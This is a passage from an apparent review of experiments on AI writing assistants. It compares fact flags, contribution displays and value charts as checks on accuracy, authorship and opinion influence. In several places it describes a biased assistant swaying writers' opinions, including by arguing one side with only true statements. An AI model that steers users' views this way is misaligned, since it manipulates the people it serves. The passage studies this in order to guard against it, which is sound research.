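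Laban and colleagues don't report how many accurate edits people rejected, so the warnings may have helped people tell accurate edits from inaccurate ones, or may just have made them wary of anything new. They also describe the task without warnings as the first one and don't mention varying the order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from having noticed errors in the first task.

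These tests are now mainly of historical interest, since they used GPT-4 and people had only minutes to edit short emails. Flagging new facts is still useful, but it catches only some of the problems an edit can cause. If a tool added dates to the office worker's leave request, it would flag them and she could check them. It would not flag "apply for leave", because the phrase adds no fact, and she might not learn from a web search how her boss would read it. The tool would probably not flag the deletion of "perhaps" from an argument either.

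### Different information, different outcomes

The table compares these measures with two from earlier experiments.

| Information | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's values (Gao and colleagues) | AI's share of the text | Lower on average, but significantly so in only one of three groups |
| Who wrote which words (Hu and colleagues) | Awareness | Writers felt better able to tell |
| A co-author's prompts (Joshi and Yeh) | Awareness | Partners felt they understood each other's thinking better |
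| New facts, with searches (Laban and colleagues) | Accuracy | Writers kept out more false edits |
| Clickable sources (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues) | Accuracy | People agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones |
| The assistant's bias (Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Opinions | No detectable protection |

A measure can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others. Suppose a writer takes 110 words of a 300-word essay from the AI, and a chart like the one in Gao and colleagues' experiment cuts this to 70. If those 70 words still include an invented reference, the essay is no more accurate. With fact flags, the writer might remove the reference but keep the other 100 or so words, so the AI's share would barely change.

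The AI's share of a text is also a poor guide to its influence on the writer's opinions. In the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, the biased assistant influenced the opinions of some writers whose essays contained none of its text. A display of the AI's contributions would have shown those essays as entirely the writers' own.

Checking facts wouldn't necessarily stop an assistant from swaying writers' opinions either, because an assistant can argue for one side using only true statements. If its suggestions about the death penalty were all accurate but all opposed it, a writer who saw a flag and checked the facts would find sources confirming each claim. The writer might then trust the assistant more without having seen the case for the other side.

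Awareness doesn't reliably change what people do either. The warnings that Röttger and colleagues tested made no reliable difference, even when they also mentioned effects of AI that writers welcome. Knowing that AI tends to exaggerate opinions doesn't help a writer identify which sentence to change, or make a confident paragraph less appealing.

A single experiment could measure all four outcomes. Writers could record their opinions some weeks beforehand, then use an opinionated model that made occasional factual errors. Some would see a chart of its values, some a display of its contributions and some a flag beside each new fact, while a control group saw none. Afterwards, the researchers could ask the writers which ideas had come from the AI, count the errors and the AI's words in the text, and survey opinions again. If the flags halved the errors but opinions shifted as much as in the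 control group, a newsroom might want the flags for checking facts but would need something else to deal with a biased assistant.
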